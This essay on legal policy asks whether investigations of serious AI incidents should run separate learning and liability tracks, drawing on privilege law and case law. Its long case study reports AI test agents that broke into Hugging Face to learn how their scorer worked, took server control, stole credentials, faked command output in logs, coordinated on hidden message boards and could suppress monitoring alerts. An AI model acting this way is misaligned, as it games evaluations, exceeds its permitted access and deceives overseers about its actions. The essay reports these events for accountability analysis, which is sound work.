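# Separating Learning from Liability in Investigations of Serious AI Incidents

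## Two reasons to investigate and the rules on who may see the results

After a plane crash, a death in hospital or a large industrial accident, investigators usually have two jobs. A root-cause analysis is a structured inquiry into the technical, human and organisational causes of the event, meant to prevent a repeat. A liability inquiry decides who must answer for the event, and may be a lawsuit, a regulator's case, a disciplinary hearing or a prosecution. Both depend on the same records and witnesses. An employee who expects a lawsuit, dismissal or criminal charges has a reason to say little to anyone, including the people who only want to know what went wrong.

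Some industries have responded by splitting investigations into two parallel tracks. On the protected track, investigators take statements and write analysis that the law shields and that people may use only for safety. On the accountability track, other investigators produce findings that they can publish and that can support lawsuits, penalties, discipline or prosecution. Whether serious AI incidents call for the same split is unsettled, and the answer depends largely on a few legal rules about who may see which material.

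### What counts as a serious AI incident

Broadly, a serious AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes grave harm, or gets past the limits its developer set in a way that could have caused such harm. Lawmakers disagree about whether to include events that only could have caused harm. The European Commission's published text of the EU's AI Act reserves the term "serious incident" for malfunctions and other events that lead to a death or serious damage to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's law on frontier developers, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a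 test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found the same disagreement across the field in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. New York has adopted California's wording, while the OECD counts only realised harm as an incident. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses a separate word, "hazard", for danger that has not yet hurt anyone. The wider definition is more useful for root-cause analysis, since a near miss can have the same causes as a disaster, but a court has much less to do when nobody was injured.

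The death of Adam Raine is an example of alleged harm to a user. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that its systems detected how serious his conversations with ChatGPT had become but did not end them (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI expressed sympathy and said it was reviewing the filing. More than a year later, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* found that families in such cases were still waiting to learn whether the law can hold the developer responsible. AI systems can also act outside their permitted limits, as in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

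### What each inquiry asks

Investigators use root-cause analysis to find the conditions that let an incident happen. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes that lead to an incident into three groups: system factors, such as training data and the code that connects a model to its tools; contextual factors, such as the task and the web pages the agent read; and errors in the agent's own processing. Suppose an agent reads a web page with hidden malicious instructions and sends a user's private data to a stranger. The agent mistook the page's text for instructions it should follow, somebody planted the text, and the developer had not filtered the agent's inputs well enough. Each cause suggests a different fix, so an analyst wants to find all three.

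Sometimes nobody knows the cause of an incident at first. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues point out that the reason was not obvious even to OpenAI, which concluded that several training changes, each apparently beneficial alone, may have combined to produce the fault. To find such causes, analysts need activity logs, system documentation and, for agents, the written reasoning that a model produces as it works. Sidhu and colleagues add organisational records showing who approved a change, what risks the team had accepted and how staff were supposed to escalate a problem. Automated records also miss things. In one study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

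A liability inquiry seeks to determine who breached which duty and what the legal consequences are. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* makes seven claims. Two are for strict product liability, which depends on whether ChatGPT had a defective design or lacked a necessary warning, however careful the company was. Two more allege negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care, in the same design and warnings. Another is under California's unfair competition law. The last two, for wrongful death and for the claims Adam Raine could have brought if alive, concern what the family may recover. The complaint names as defendants OpenAI companies, their chief executive, Sam Altman, and ten "John Doe" employees, who are placeholders for people the family may identify later.

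Governments bring such cases too. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the suits as sharing counsel and long identical passages. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the states argue that the harms were foreseeable and that OpenAI misled people about its safety testing; OpenAI replies that it has built protections for children and continues to improve them. Foreseeability matters to both inquiries, but for different reasons. If a team expected a failure, an analyst will want to know why it didn't act, while a claimant's lawyer can use the expectation as evidence of a breach.

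### One sentence, under seven rules

An invented case makes the legal rules easier to tell apart. A company leaves a coding agent running in a sealed test environment. At 2.10 a.m. a monitor alerts the engineer on duty that the agent has opened an outside connection. The engineer reads the alert, assumes it is another false alarm and does nothing. By morning the agent has entered a medical supplier's computers and deleted its orders. Two days later the engineer tells an investigator, "I saw the alert and let the run continue."

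The inquiry now has four sorts of material in front of it:

- **Facts:** what happened, including that the engineer saw the alert.
- **Original records:** the alert, the log entry showing when the engineer opened it, a message to a colleague that night. People and machines made these in the ordinary course of work, before or apart from any investigation.
- **Statements:** what witnesses tell investigators afterwards, such as the engineer's sentence.
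- **Analysis:** what investigators conclude, for instance that weeks of false alarms had taught staff to ignore the monitor.

Without special protection, the supplier can get all of this through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to provide relevant documents and testimony. US evidence rules also generally let a claimant use an employee's statement about the job against the employer. Each of the following rules limits that access or its consequences.

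*Privilege* is a legal right to withhold relevant information from a court or an opposing party. The privilege between lawyer and client is the oldest privilege for confidential communications. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court described its purpose as encouraging "full and frank communication". The Court extended it to employees well below the top of a company when they speak to the company's lawyers, on their superiors' instructions, so that the company can get legal advice. The privilege belongs to the company, so an engineer cannot use it to stop the company from disclosing what they told its lawyers.

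*Waiver* is the loss of a privilege, usually because its holder has voluntarily disclosed the material. A company that shows its interview notes to a newspaper may be unable to withhold them from the supplier afterwards. In many courts, showing them to a regulator can have the same effect.

*Work product* is material that someone prepares because they expect litigation. Under the federal rules, an opponent can obtain it only by showing that they have a substantial need for it and cannot get the equivalent without undue hardship. Lawyers' notes of what witnesses told them receive more protection because they tend to reveal the lawyer's thinking. The U.S. Supreme Court required "a far stronger showing" before a judge could order the release of such notes.

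A *confidentiality duty* forbids a holder of information to disclose it, but does not necessarily keep the information out of court. An official under such a duty must refuse a reporter's request for a document, but a judge may still be able to order its release. Similarly, the California law in AGORA exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but the wording of that exemption does not make them privileged in a lawsuit.

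A *use bar* lets an agency publish a finding but forbids its use as evidence in court. *Immunity* protects a person or company from a penalty or claim without restricting the use or disclosure of the information. A regulator that promises not to fine engineers who report promptly has granted them immunity from that fine, but it can still publish everything they said.

| Rule that applies to the interview | Who can obtain the sentence | What they can do with it |
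|---|---|---|
| No protection | The supplier, through discovery; a prosecutor, by subpoena | Use it as evidence against the company or the engineer |
| Privilege, where the company's lawyer held the interview | The company | Take legal advice on it, repair the monitor, discipline the engineer; outsiders cannot compel its release |
| Privilege after waiver | The company and the supplier | The same as with no protection |
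| Work product, covering notes made for an expected lawsuit | The company; the supplier only if a judge accepts a strong showing of need | Use it in the case if the judge orders its release |
| Confidentiality duty on a government agency | The agency; possibly the supplier, by court order | The agency can act on it within its powers; the supplier can use what a court releases |
| Use bar on a published finding that repeats the sentence | Anyone | Read it, report it and learn from it, but not offer the finding as evidence |
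| Immunity for the engineer from a regulator's fine | Anyone whom no other rule stops | Anything except fine the engineer; the supplier can still sue |

### Facts and communications about facts

Privilege keeps less secret than it first appears to, because it protects communications with a lawyer but not the facts in them. In *Upjohn*, a drug company discovered that a foreign subsidiary had paid government officials to win business. Its general counsel sent questionnaires to managers abroad and interviewed staff, and the tax authority demanded the replies and the notes. The U.S. Supreme Court protected the employees' communications. Under its ruling, nobody can make a client reveal what they said or wrote to a lawyer, but the client can't withhold a relevant fact just because they
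 told it to the lawyer. The tax authority had a list of the employees involved and was free to question them, and it had already interviewed about 25.

Litigants still get this wrong. McGuireWoods' *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025), a law firm's case note, describes a former deputy sheriff in Colorado who sued over the handling of a hearing disability and asked for the notes of the county lawyer who had investigated. The deputy argued that the notes probably contained mostly facts. In September 2025 the federal court refused the request because the deputy's lawyer could get the facts by questioning the witnesses.

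In the invented case, a privilege over the interview protects only the engineer's conversation with the investigator. The supplier's lawyer can still demand the alert, the log entry and the message to the colleague, and the company does not make them privileged by sending copies to its own lawyers. The supplier's lawyer can also question the engineer under oath before trial about whether they saw the alert and what they did next.

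That can still matter a good deal in practice. Sworn questioning may come a year or more after the event, when memory has faded and the engineer has taken legal advice. The questioner also has to know enough to ask about the alert. An engineer who fears prosecution may refuse to answer under the constitutional right against self-incrimination. The investigators' analysis is even harder to replace, because the supplier would need its own expert to go through the logs and work out why staff had stopped trusting the monitor. In *Upjohn*, the Court accepted that having the company's notes would have been more convenient for the government, but held that convenience did not justify making the company hand them over.

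### The case for separation and the case against it

Supporters of separate tracks argue that witnesses who fear liability may withhold what investigators need to learn. An engineer who might become one of the "John Doe" employees in a complaint has little to gain by telling a root-cause analyst that earlier alarms went unread. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) observes that systems serving both learning and accountability are rare, because the two goals often require opposite designs. For example, a voluntary channel to a regulator fails if the prospect of fines keeps people from using it. The paper suggests that pursuing both goals could require separate systems. Fear may also affect what people write down. The Supreme Court warned in 1947, in a passage that *Upjohn* repeats, that without protection for lawyers' files "much of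 what is now put down in writing would remain unwritten". In *Upjohn*, the government argued that the risk of liability would make companies seek legal advice even without protection, and the Court answered that the depth and quality of their investigations would suffer. Supporters add that claimants can still obtain the original records, so a protected track withholds only what witnesses might never have said without it. How far protection actually increases reporting is an empirical question.

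Opponents argue that a protected track would let an AI developer withhold the clearest account of what went wrong from the people it harmed. The developer already holds the logs, employs the witnesses and understands the system, while an injured user has almost nothing. If the law shielded the analysis, a bereaved family would have to pay to reconstruct an explanation that the company already had. The appeals court in *Upjohn*, whose decision was later reversed, feared that a broad privilege would encourage senior managers to ignore unpleasant facts and would create a "zone of silence" over corporate affairs. A company could also deliberately steer damaging material into the protected track by having staff report problems only to its investigators and never in ordinary messages. Opponents also see liability as a safety measure, because the prospect of paying for harm gives developers a reason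 to prevent it, and lawsuits bring out internal knowledge that no company would volunteer. Not everyone accepts that learning and liability need separate channels. The European Commission, for example, expects the AI Act's single duty to report serious incidents both to detect risks early and to ensure accountability.

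## How the July 2026 Hugging Face incident was investigated

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's servers, mainly, it seems, to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. No law provided for separate inquiries to learn from the incident and to determine liability. OpenAI, outside researchers, state attorneys general, a Senate subcommittee and private litigants all sought much of the same evidence. California sued within about four months.

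### Warnings and decisions from May to July

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives the fullest chronology. Fifteen state attorneys general had already sent the company a letter threatening action, so it had good reason to choose its words carefully, which makes its admissions better evidence than its explanations.

| Date | What staff knew | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules | Testing continued |
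| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning inside the research network; responders traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5–7 July | After a server failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | Took the server offline, blocked the known weakness and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI had not detected the break-in | Testing continued |
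| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | Asked, as a customer, whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led responders to Hugging Face credentials that agents had taken | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face; announced the incident on 21 July |
| 23–29 July | Staff found one more version of the main model still running | Shut down the model family in stages, the last version on 29 July |

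The entry for 27 June matters most to both kinds of inquiry. The on-call staff were in a similar position to the engineer in the invented case, who saw an alert and let a run continue. An analyst would want to know whether they thought the message board was harmless, doubted their authority to stop an expensive test, or had seen too many false alarms. OpenAI reports their advice without giving a reason for it, and leaves the alert out of the table of key technical events at the end of the report. It also says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response either did not know about the message board the responders had found or did not see why it mattered. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

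### What OpenAI and its invited reviewers examined

Most of OpenAI's report is a technical post-mortem. It attributes the agents' behaviour to a combination of impossible test tasks, a model that kept trying for a very long time, and messages between agents that drew them away from their assignments. The remedies cover staff procedures as well as software. The most severe alerts will now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also promises to settle who may stop a test, which suggests that this was unclear in June. But it left its handling of such incidents to a separate review, which was unfinished when the report came out.

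Lawyers were involved from early on. OpenAI says it worked with outside counsel and with experts "retained to assist counsel", including the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike. Hiring experts through lawyers can help a company claim later that the experts' work is privileged or is work product. It is unclear whether OpenAI had this in mind, since companies commonly respond to serious security breaches this way.

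OpenAI also announced that it would work with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on an assessment of the models' behaviour. METR had been pressing for independent root-cause investigations of misbehaving agents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

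OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message boards in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Almost every transcript the reviewers read dated from 7 July or later, the narrower window given in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They saw one transcript from before 6 July and relied on OpenAI's assurance that they had missed no critical step in between. OpenAI and the reviewers agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, their actions and reasoning, and whether they concealed things or worked together. The seventh, added at OpenAI's request, was whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

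The agreement excluded these subjects:

- whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- how training had produced the behaviour;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how far the security breach extended;
- the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and of its planned fixes.

The reviewers could not run the main model, an unreleased research system that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from using it. The reviewers could not search OpenAI's systems directly, but they could request data, and METR describes the company as forthcoming. They also spoke in some depth with nine researchers. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the terms. It allowed thirty verbatim extracts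 from the models' written reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in METR's private report. METR states that, except where noted in the public report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

Some of these limits changed the findings. The original plan was a single two-day visit with a selection of about 285 transcripts. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Greenblatt, who wrote afterwards that the reviewers' understanding of what had happened "shifted greatly". Had the review ended on schedule, the public would have received a noticeably different account.

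Even the fuller set was too large for three people to read, so they handed much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR warns that it could not rule out deception by that model. The original records were also not fully reliable, because agents had faked the output of a command in at least 96 transcripts. All the cases the reviewers found were small experiments, but a court or safety board that relied on such logs would have to check them for tampering by the system under investigation.

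The review established a good deal about the agents, including how about 1,200 of them came to share a message board and why many joined an attack they recognised as outside their task. It was not meant to explain why people at OpenAI let the tests continue, so the two reports of 26 August (37 pages from OpenAI and 91 from METR and Redwood, by Fortune's count) leave the decisions made in May, June and July largely unexamined.

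### Demands from the states and Congress

On 3 August, between METR's first and second visits, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They asked it to preserve eleven categories of material, including anything about an "internal review" or "internal investigation" of the intrusion and any complaint about testing safeguards. They warned that a court could punish the loss of such evidence. They also demanded that OpenAI stop tests of this kind until it could show that it ran them safely, and that it not retaliate against employees for protected whistleblowing.

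Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall then announced a subpoena to OpenAI under the state's deceptive trade practices law in a press release of 24 August, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The subpoena, *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007*, contains 16 requests. In Request 1, the Attorney General asks OpenAI to identify everyone involved in the intrusion or in the testing that led to it. Request 8 is much broader, covering every employee, officer or agent who has raised "any concern or complaint" about the safety or security of any model testing, with no date limit and no link to Hugging Face. Request 9 is for the related documents.

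Those names would help Marshall show what OpenAI knew, but asking for them could deter future warnings. An engineer who objects to a test in writing now has some reason to expect that a state investigator will learn their name, whatever the earlier letter said about retaliation. No published evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI kept quiet for this reason.

The subpoena also covers material that people produced in order to learn. Request 2 is for all documents relating to the intrusion, wording broad enough to include METR's private reports to OpenAI. The company may withhold or redact privileged documents, but it must list each one's author, recipients, date, subject and applicable privilege.

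In September, Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, sent OpenAI 16 questions with a deadline of 1 October and asked for a wide range of documents. According to *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (Solender and Curi, 2026), Hawley was responding to OpenAI's own report, called the company's handling of the test "reckless" and complained that it had redacted important details. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer-protection law, and the attorneys general of Montana and Florida are also looking into the incident, according to a list in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026).

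Private litigation began in late September, when a public interest law nonprofit sued in a California state court. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the nonprofit argues that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running without proper safeguards and broke California law by failing to restrain them.

### California's suit and the charge of obstruction

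California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices and of using a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. It names two OpenAI entities and up to 100 unidentified defendants. Bonta relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, which is interference with rights that a whole community shares. The state wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, repayment of money, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the competition law.

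In the complaint, Bonta alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" the state's investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The complaint says OpenAI answered the subpoenas with a little public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI had also told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. That is a large gap if the figures are right, but outsiders can't tell whether the undisclosed incidents were trivial without a description of each one.

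OpenAI says it has been open about the incident. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to an "extensive and transparent effort" since July, including the technical and independent reports, and said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes a longer version of the statement from CNBC, in which OpenAI also says it notified the affected organisations. Neither version addresses the complaint about the subpoena answers.

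No judge has tested any of this yet. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta repeated the accusations in a newsletter on 22 November. Press coverage up to then describes no answer or motion from OpenAI in court. The dispute over the subpoenas may depend on what OpenAI withheld and on what grounds.

### Whether to blame the agents or the managers

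In the complaint, Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI systems as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Nguyen and colleagues had made a similar argument two weeks earlier. They object to words such as "rogue" and "misaligned" because these draw attention to a machine's supposed intentions and away from the people who set its goals, loosened its restrictions and chose to resume testing. They warn that starting an inquiry with why the model behaved as it did could help the company build its defence. They would treat the incident as a conventional failure of safeguards, for which a company can be held responsible.

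METR's terms partly support this criticism, since nearly all the agreed questions were about the agents and the terms excluded management's response. But Nguyen and colleagues overstate what staff knew. Their chronology lists 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages under the alert of 27 June. METR dates that traffic to 8–13 July, on a board the agents set up after OpenAI had replaced the server. The problem responders found in June was serious, but smaller than the one the article describes.

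Investigators also need not focus only on the agents or only on the managers. Developers need to know why agents joined an attack they recognised as out of scope, because closer supervision would not remove that tendency from the next model. But OpenAI's arrangements gave outsiders far more access to the agents' behaviour than to the managers' decisions.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

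Around 1 October, OpenAI parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company first said they had broken its rules for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentioned reports that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

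*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) describes the researchers' own account, which they gave in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, and the company's reply. Korbak wrote separately that OpenAI had cited the way he communicated with METR as the reason for firing him, without giving details, and that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes that all three were fired for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests. The three feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had discouraged a culture of open disagreement about safety.

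OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what the researchers had shared.

Both sides agree that the dismissals happened and that OpenAI's stated reason was the handling of information. They disagree about the motive, and outsiders cannot settle it without knowing what information the researchers and METR exchanged. California had served its subpoena a day or so earlier, but in Chan's report neither side connects the two events. Whoever is right, if staff believe they can be fired for a badly judged conversation with an invited reviewer, they have a reason to say less to the next one. Protection against lawsuits would not remove that reason, so they would need protection from their employer.

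### Two readings of the same events

Supporters of a protected track can read this as evidence that lawsuits discourage candour. Within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, 15 attorneys general had told the company to preserve its internal reviews for possible use against it. Hawley opened an inquiry because of what OpenAI published. According to Boone, California's complaint also cites later OpenAI disclosures about internal agents that could suppress monitoring alerts and about the difficulty of supervising more capable models. A company lawyer could reasonably conclude that each admission adds legal risk.

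OpenAI's conduct only partly supports the inference that companies will therefore admit less. The company kept publishing uncomfortable findings after the subpoenas began to arrive, but according to California, it gave investigators very little. METR offers more direct evidence of caution. It acknowledges that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this worry affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. METR was concerned about keeping access that companies grant voluntarily, and it does not mention lawsuits.

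The opposing reading starts from OpenAI's control of the evidence. OpenAI chose the reviewers, set the dates, agreed the questions and could redact the result. Jackson and Ford credit the company for bringing in respected researchers but object that a developer with so much at stake decided "who the investigators were and what they saw". Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR reviewers, has said that the public should not have to rely on companies to volunteer data or invite investigators. If OpenAI had also held a privilege over the analysis, it could have withheld the analysis from California while still deciding what METR could examine.

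The reasons OpenAI gave for its limits fit this second reading better. It cited intellectual property for the redactions METR describes, and said it ended the review period on 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened that day. If those were the real reasons, legal protection from lawsuits would not have led OpenAI to release more. The scope also predates the states' letter by five days, although OpenAI could easily have expected legal trouble by then and had no reason to give it as a motive.

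The documents clearly show company control of the investigation, but fear of liability can only be inferred from them. This is strong evidence against giving developers a new right to keep their own inquiries secret. It is weaker evidence against a protected track under a public body that could choose its own questions and compel records. Such a body could have asked the on-call staff why they let the test continue on 27 June.

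## Why courts rarely protect a company's own critical review

Suppose OpenAI wrote a frank internal account of why its on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June. California and the private claimants would want to read it. OpenAI might ask a judge to let it withhold the account under the self-critical analysis privilege, which some US courts have recognised for an organisation's candid review of its own failures. Judges developed this privilege case by case, without a statute, and it is the closest thing in US law to a protected track that a company could run itself. But OpenAI would probably lose, and would find out only long after interviewing its staff.

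### From a hospital death to a four-part test

The privilege began with the death of a patient, Frank Bredice, in December 1966. To keep its accreditation, Doctors Hospital had to hold staff meetings that evaluated patients' care. When Bredice's estate sued for malpractice, it asked for the minutes of any meeting about his treatment or death. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal trial court in Washington refused the request. It reasoned that doctors would not criticise colleagues frankly if a plaintiff could later use their words in court, and that patients in general would suffer. Judge Vinson (1994), in *Reichhold Chemicals, Inc. v. Textron, Inc.*, notes that the court also considered later opinions of the treatment irrelevant to the case. A plaintiff could still get the minutes in "extraordinary circumstances".

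Courts went on to apply the idea to accounting records, railroad accident reports, product safety assessments and employers' reviews of their own hiring. In medicine, state legislatures largely took over, and by the late 1980s nearly every state had a statute protecting doctors' reviews of patient care. In other fields, protection still depended on whether the judge accepted the privilege and on what conditions.

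The conditions that trial courts now use most often come from Judge Hall, in *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.* (1992), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Hall took three requirements from a note in the *Harvard Law Review* and added one about confidentiality. A company has to show that:

1. The information came from a critical analysis that the company made of itself. A log or a bare chronology would not qualify.
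2. The public has a strong interest in the free flow of that type of information. Courts usually look for a benefit to public health or safety.
3. Disclosure would curtail that flow, so that companies would carry out fewer or less honest reviews in future.
4. The company prepared the document in the expectation that it would stay confidential, and has in fact kept it so.

A company that proves all four can usually withhold only its opinions and recommendations. It still has to hand over the facts in the same report.

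### Reviews before an accident and reviews after it

In December 1988 Kevin Dowling, first mate on a cruise ship in Hawaii, slipped on deck and seriously injured his back. He blamed oil from a leaking fitting that guided the mooring lines, and asked for the previous year's minutes of the ship's safety committee. The company produced heavily redacted excerpts from four meetings and withheld the rest. Two of the ship's officers relied on an early ruling in the company's favour to avoid saying who had known about the leak. A jury found against Dowling, but the Ninth Circuit ordered the company to produce the minutes and gave him a new trial.

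Hall thought that companies would rarely give up routine safety reviews just because a court might see them, since companies want to avoid lawsuits and a reputation for danger drives away customers and staff. Carmakers had kept reviewing safety even after a cost memorandum exposed Ford to enormous punitive damages. She also doubted that most such reviews are secret, since there is little point in collecting information about hazards on a ship and then hiding it. She did not think it unfair to make a company hand over a review it had chosen to carry out. The minutes could show what the company knew before the accident, whether it thought the leak was dangerous and what it did about it. Without records like these, a claimant would find it very hard to prove that a manufacturer acted with malice or concealed a danger.

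Hall argued that fear of disclosure is more likely to stifle investigations after an accident than routine reviews. She thought it would be perverse to assume that people hold back in a routine review for fear of the very lawsuits it is meant to prevent. US evidence law makes a similar allowance, because a claimant generally cannot use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence. But Hall did not have to decide whether post-accident reviews were protected, so her remarks did not oblige any court to protect one.

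Judge Vinson had to decide whether to protect a company's self-critical analysis in a case brought by Reichhold, a chemical company that was cleaning up a polluted factory site in Florida and had sued former owners for the cost. Reichhold produced about 35,000 pages and withheld 13 documents solely as self-critical analysis. Vinson thought companies in that position had to choose between investigating a failure thoroughly, which would create evidence against them, and avoiding a record, which could leave the public in danger. He therefore protected confidential reports on the causes of past pollution, unless the other side could show a special need for them. Risk assessments that a company made before deciding to act remained open to discovery, because they reveal what it knew. After reading all 13 documents, he let Reichhold withhold six.

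In railroad cases the privilege has sometimes covered very little. In *Granger v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* (1987), an injured Amtrak electrician sought an internal committee's report. The judge let Amtrak withhold the sections headed "Accident Analysis" and "Committee Recommendations". But according to Judge Burroughs in *In re Block Island Fishing, Inc.* (2018), the sections headed "Cause" and "Contributing Factors" were open to discovery, and a root-cause analysis is done to produce exactly those findings. In *Morgan v. Union Pacific Railroad* (1998), Judge Williams assumed that the privilege existed and applied Hall's test, then ordered the railroad to release two reports on how a railway police officer was hurt. The railroad had never shown that the reports were confidential. Williams added that the railroad's interest in secrecy did not clearly outweigh the officer's need to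 prove what caused the injury.

### Why most judges refuse

Federal judges may develop new privileges, but the U.S. Supreme Court has told them to do so sparingly. Its leading case is *University of Pennsylvania v. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (1990). Rosalie Tung, an associate professor, alleged that the university had denied her tenure because of her race, sex and national origin. The Commission, which investigates discrimination at work, subpoenaed her tenure file and those of five male colleagues. The university tried to withhold the confidential assessments in those files.

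The justices unanimously refused to create the privilege. They held that courts must construe privileges strictly and that balancing such interests is mainly the legislature's job. They were especially reluctant to create a privilege where Congress had considered the competing concerns and not provided one. They also expected many similar claims from other employers, such as publishers and law firms, and saw no principle that would limit them. Congress has since passed a law protecting hospitals' safety analysis, and a judge could conclude from that that AI companies should ask Congress too.

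The university had also argued that disclosure would make reviewers less frank. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that some might be, but thought others would back up their judgements with specific examples. This reasoning partly applies to incident reviews, since an engineer who expects outsiders to read a criticism may take more care to support it with log entries. But unlike a tenure reviewer, who is judging somebody else's work, the engineer may have to admit their own mistake, and careful drafting does not make that admission any safer.

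Some later courts have read the decision as implicitly rejecting the self-critical analysis privilege. Burroughs disagreed, because courts ordinarily recognise the privilege only where it serves a specific and important public goal, such as safety. But she also quoted an earlier ruling that puts a "heavy burden" on the company to prove that disclosure would have a substantial chilling effect.

Companies have had even less success keeping their reviews from government agencies. In *Federal Trade Commission v. TRW, Inc.*, decided by Judge McGowan (1980), a credit reporting company had audited its own branches when it became convinced that the FTC was about to bring a complaint. The FTC later subpoenaed 167 audit reports and branch managers' responses, and the federal appeals court in Washington enforced the subpoena. McGowan reasoned that the privilege exists to serve the public interest, and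 that the public also has a strong interest in letting agencies investigate quickly. Congress had also given the FTC a broad right to documents, which left judges little room to second-guess it. Courts had refused the privilege against government requests "with apparent uniformity".

Eight years after Hall's decision, the Ninth Circuit declined in a footnote to recognise the privilege. Judge Fisher's opinion in *Union Pacific Railroad Co. v. Mower* (2000) concerned a broad injunction that barred a former employee, Brent Mower, from revealing confidential information from his time at the railroad. According to Lanski's summary of the case, *Union Pacific Railroad Company v. Brent Mower*, Mower's own agreement to keep quiet expired at the end of 1995, and another former employee sued the railroad over injuries in 1997. The footnote is weaker authority than it looks. The case was in federal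 court because the parties came from different states, and state law generally decides what is privileged in such cases.

Judges who refuse the privilege often also make the practical argument that companies would investigate anyway. Hall made this argument about routine reviews, but it has some force after an accident too. An AI developer has to find a fault before it can safely run the model again, and its customers will want an explanation. If the investigation will happen regardless, keeping it secret deprives the claimant of evidence without benefiting the public.

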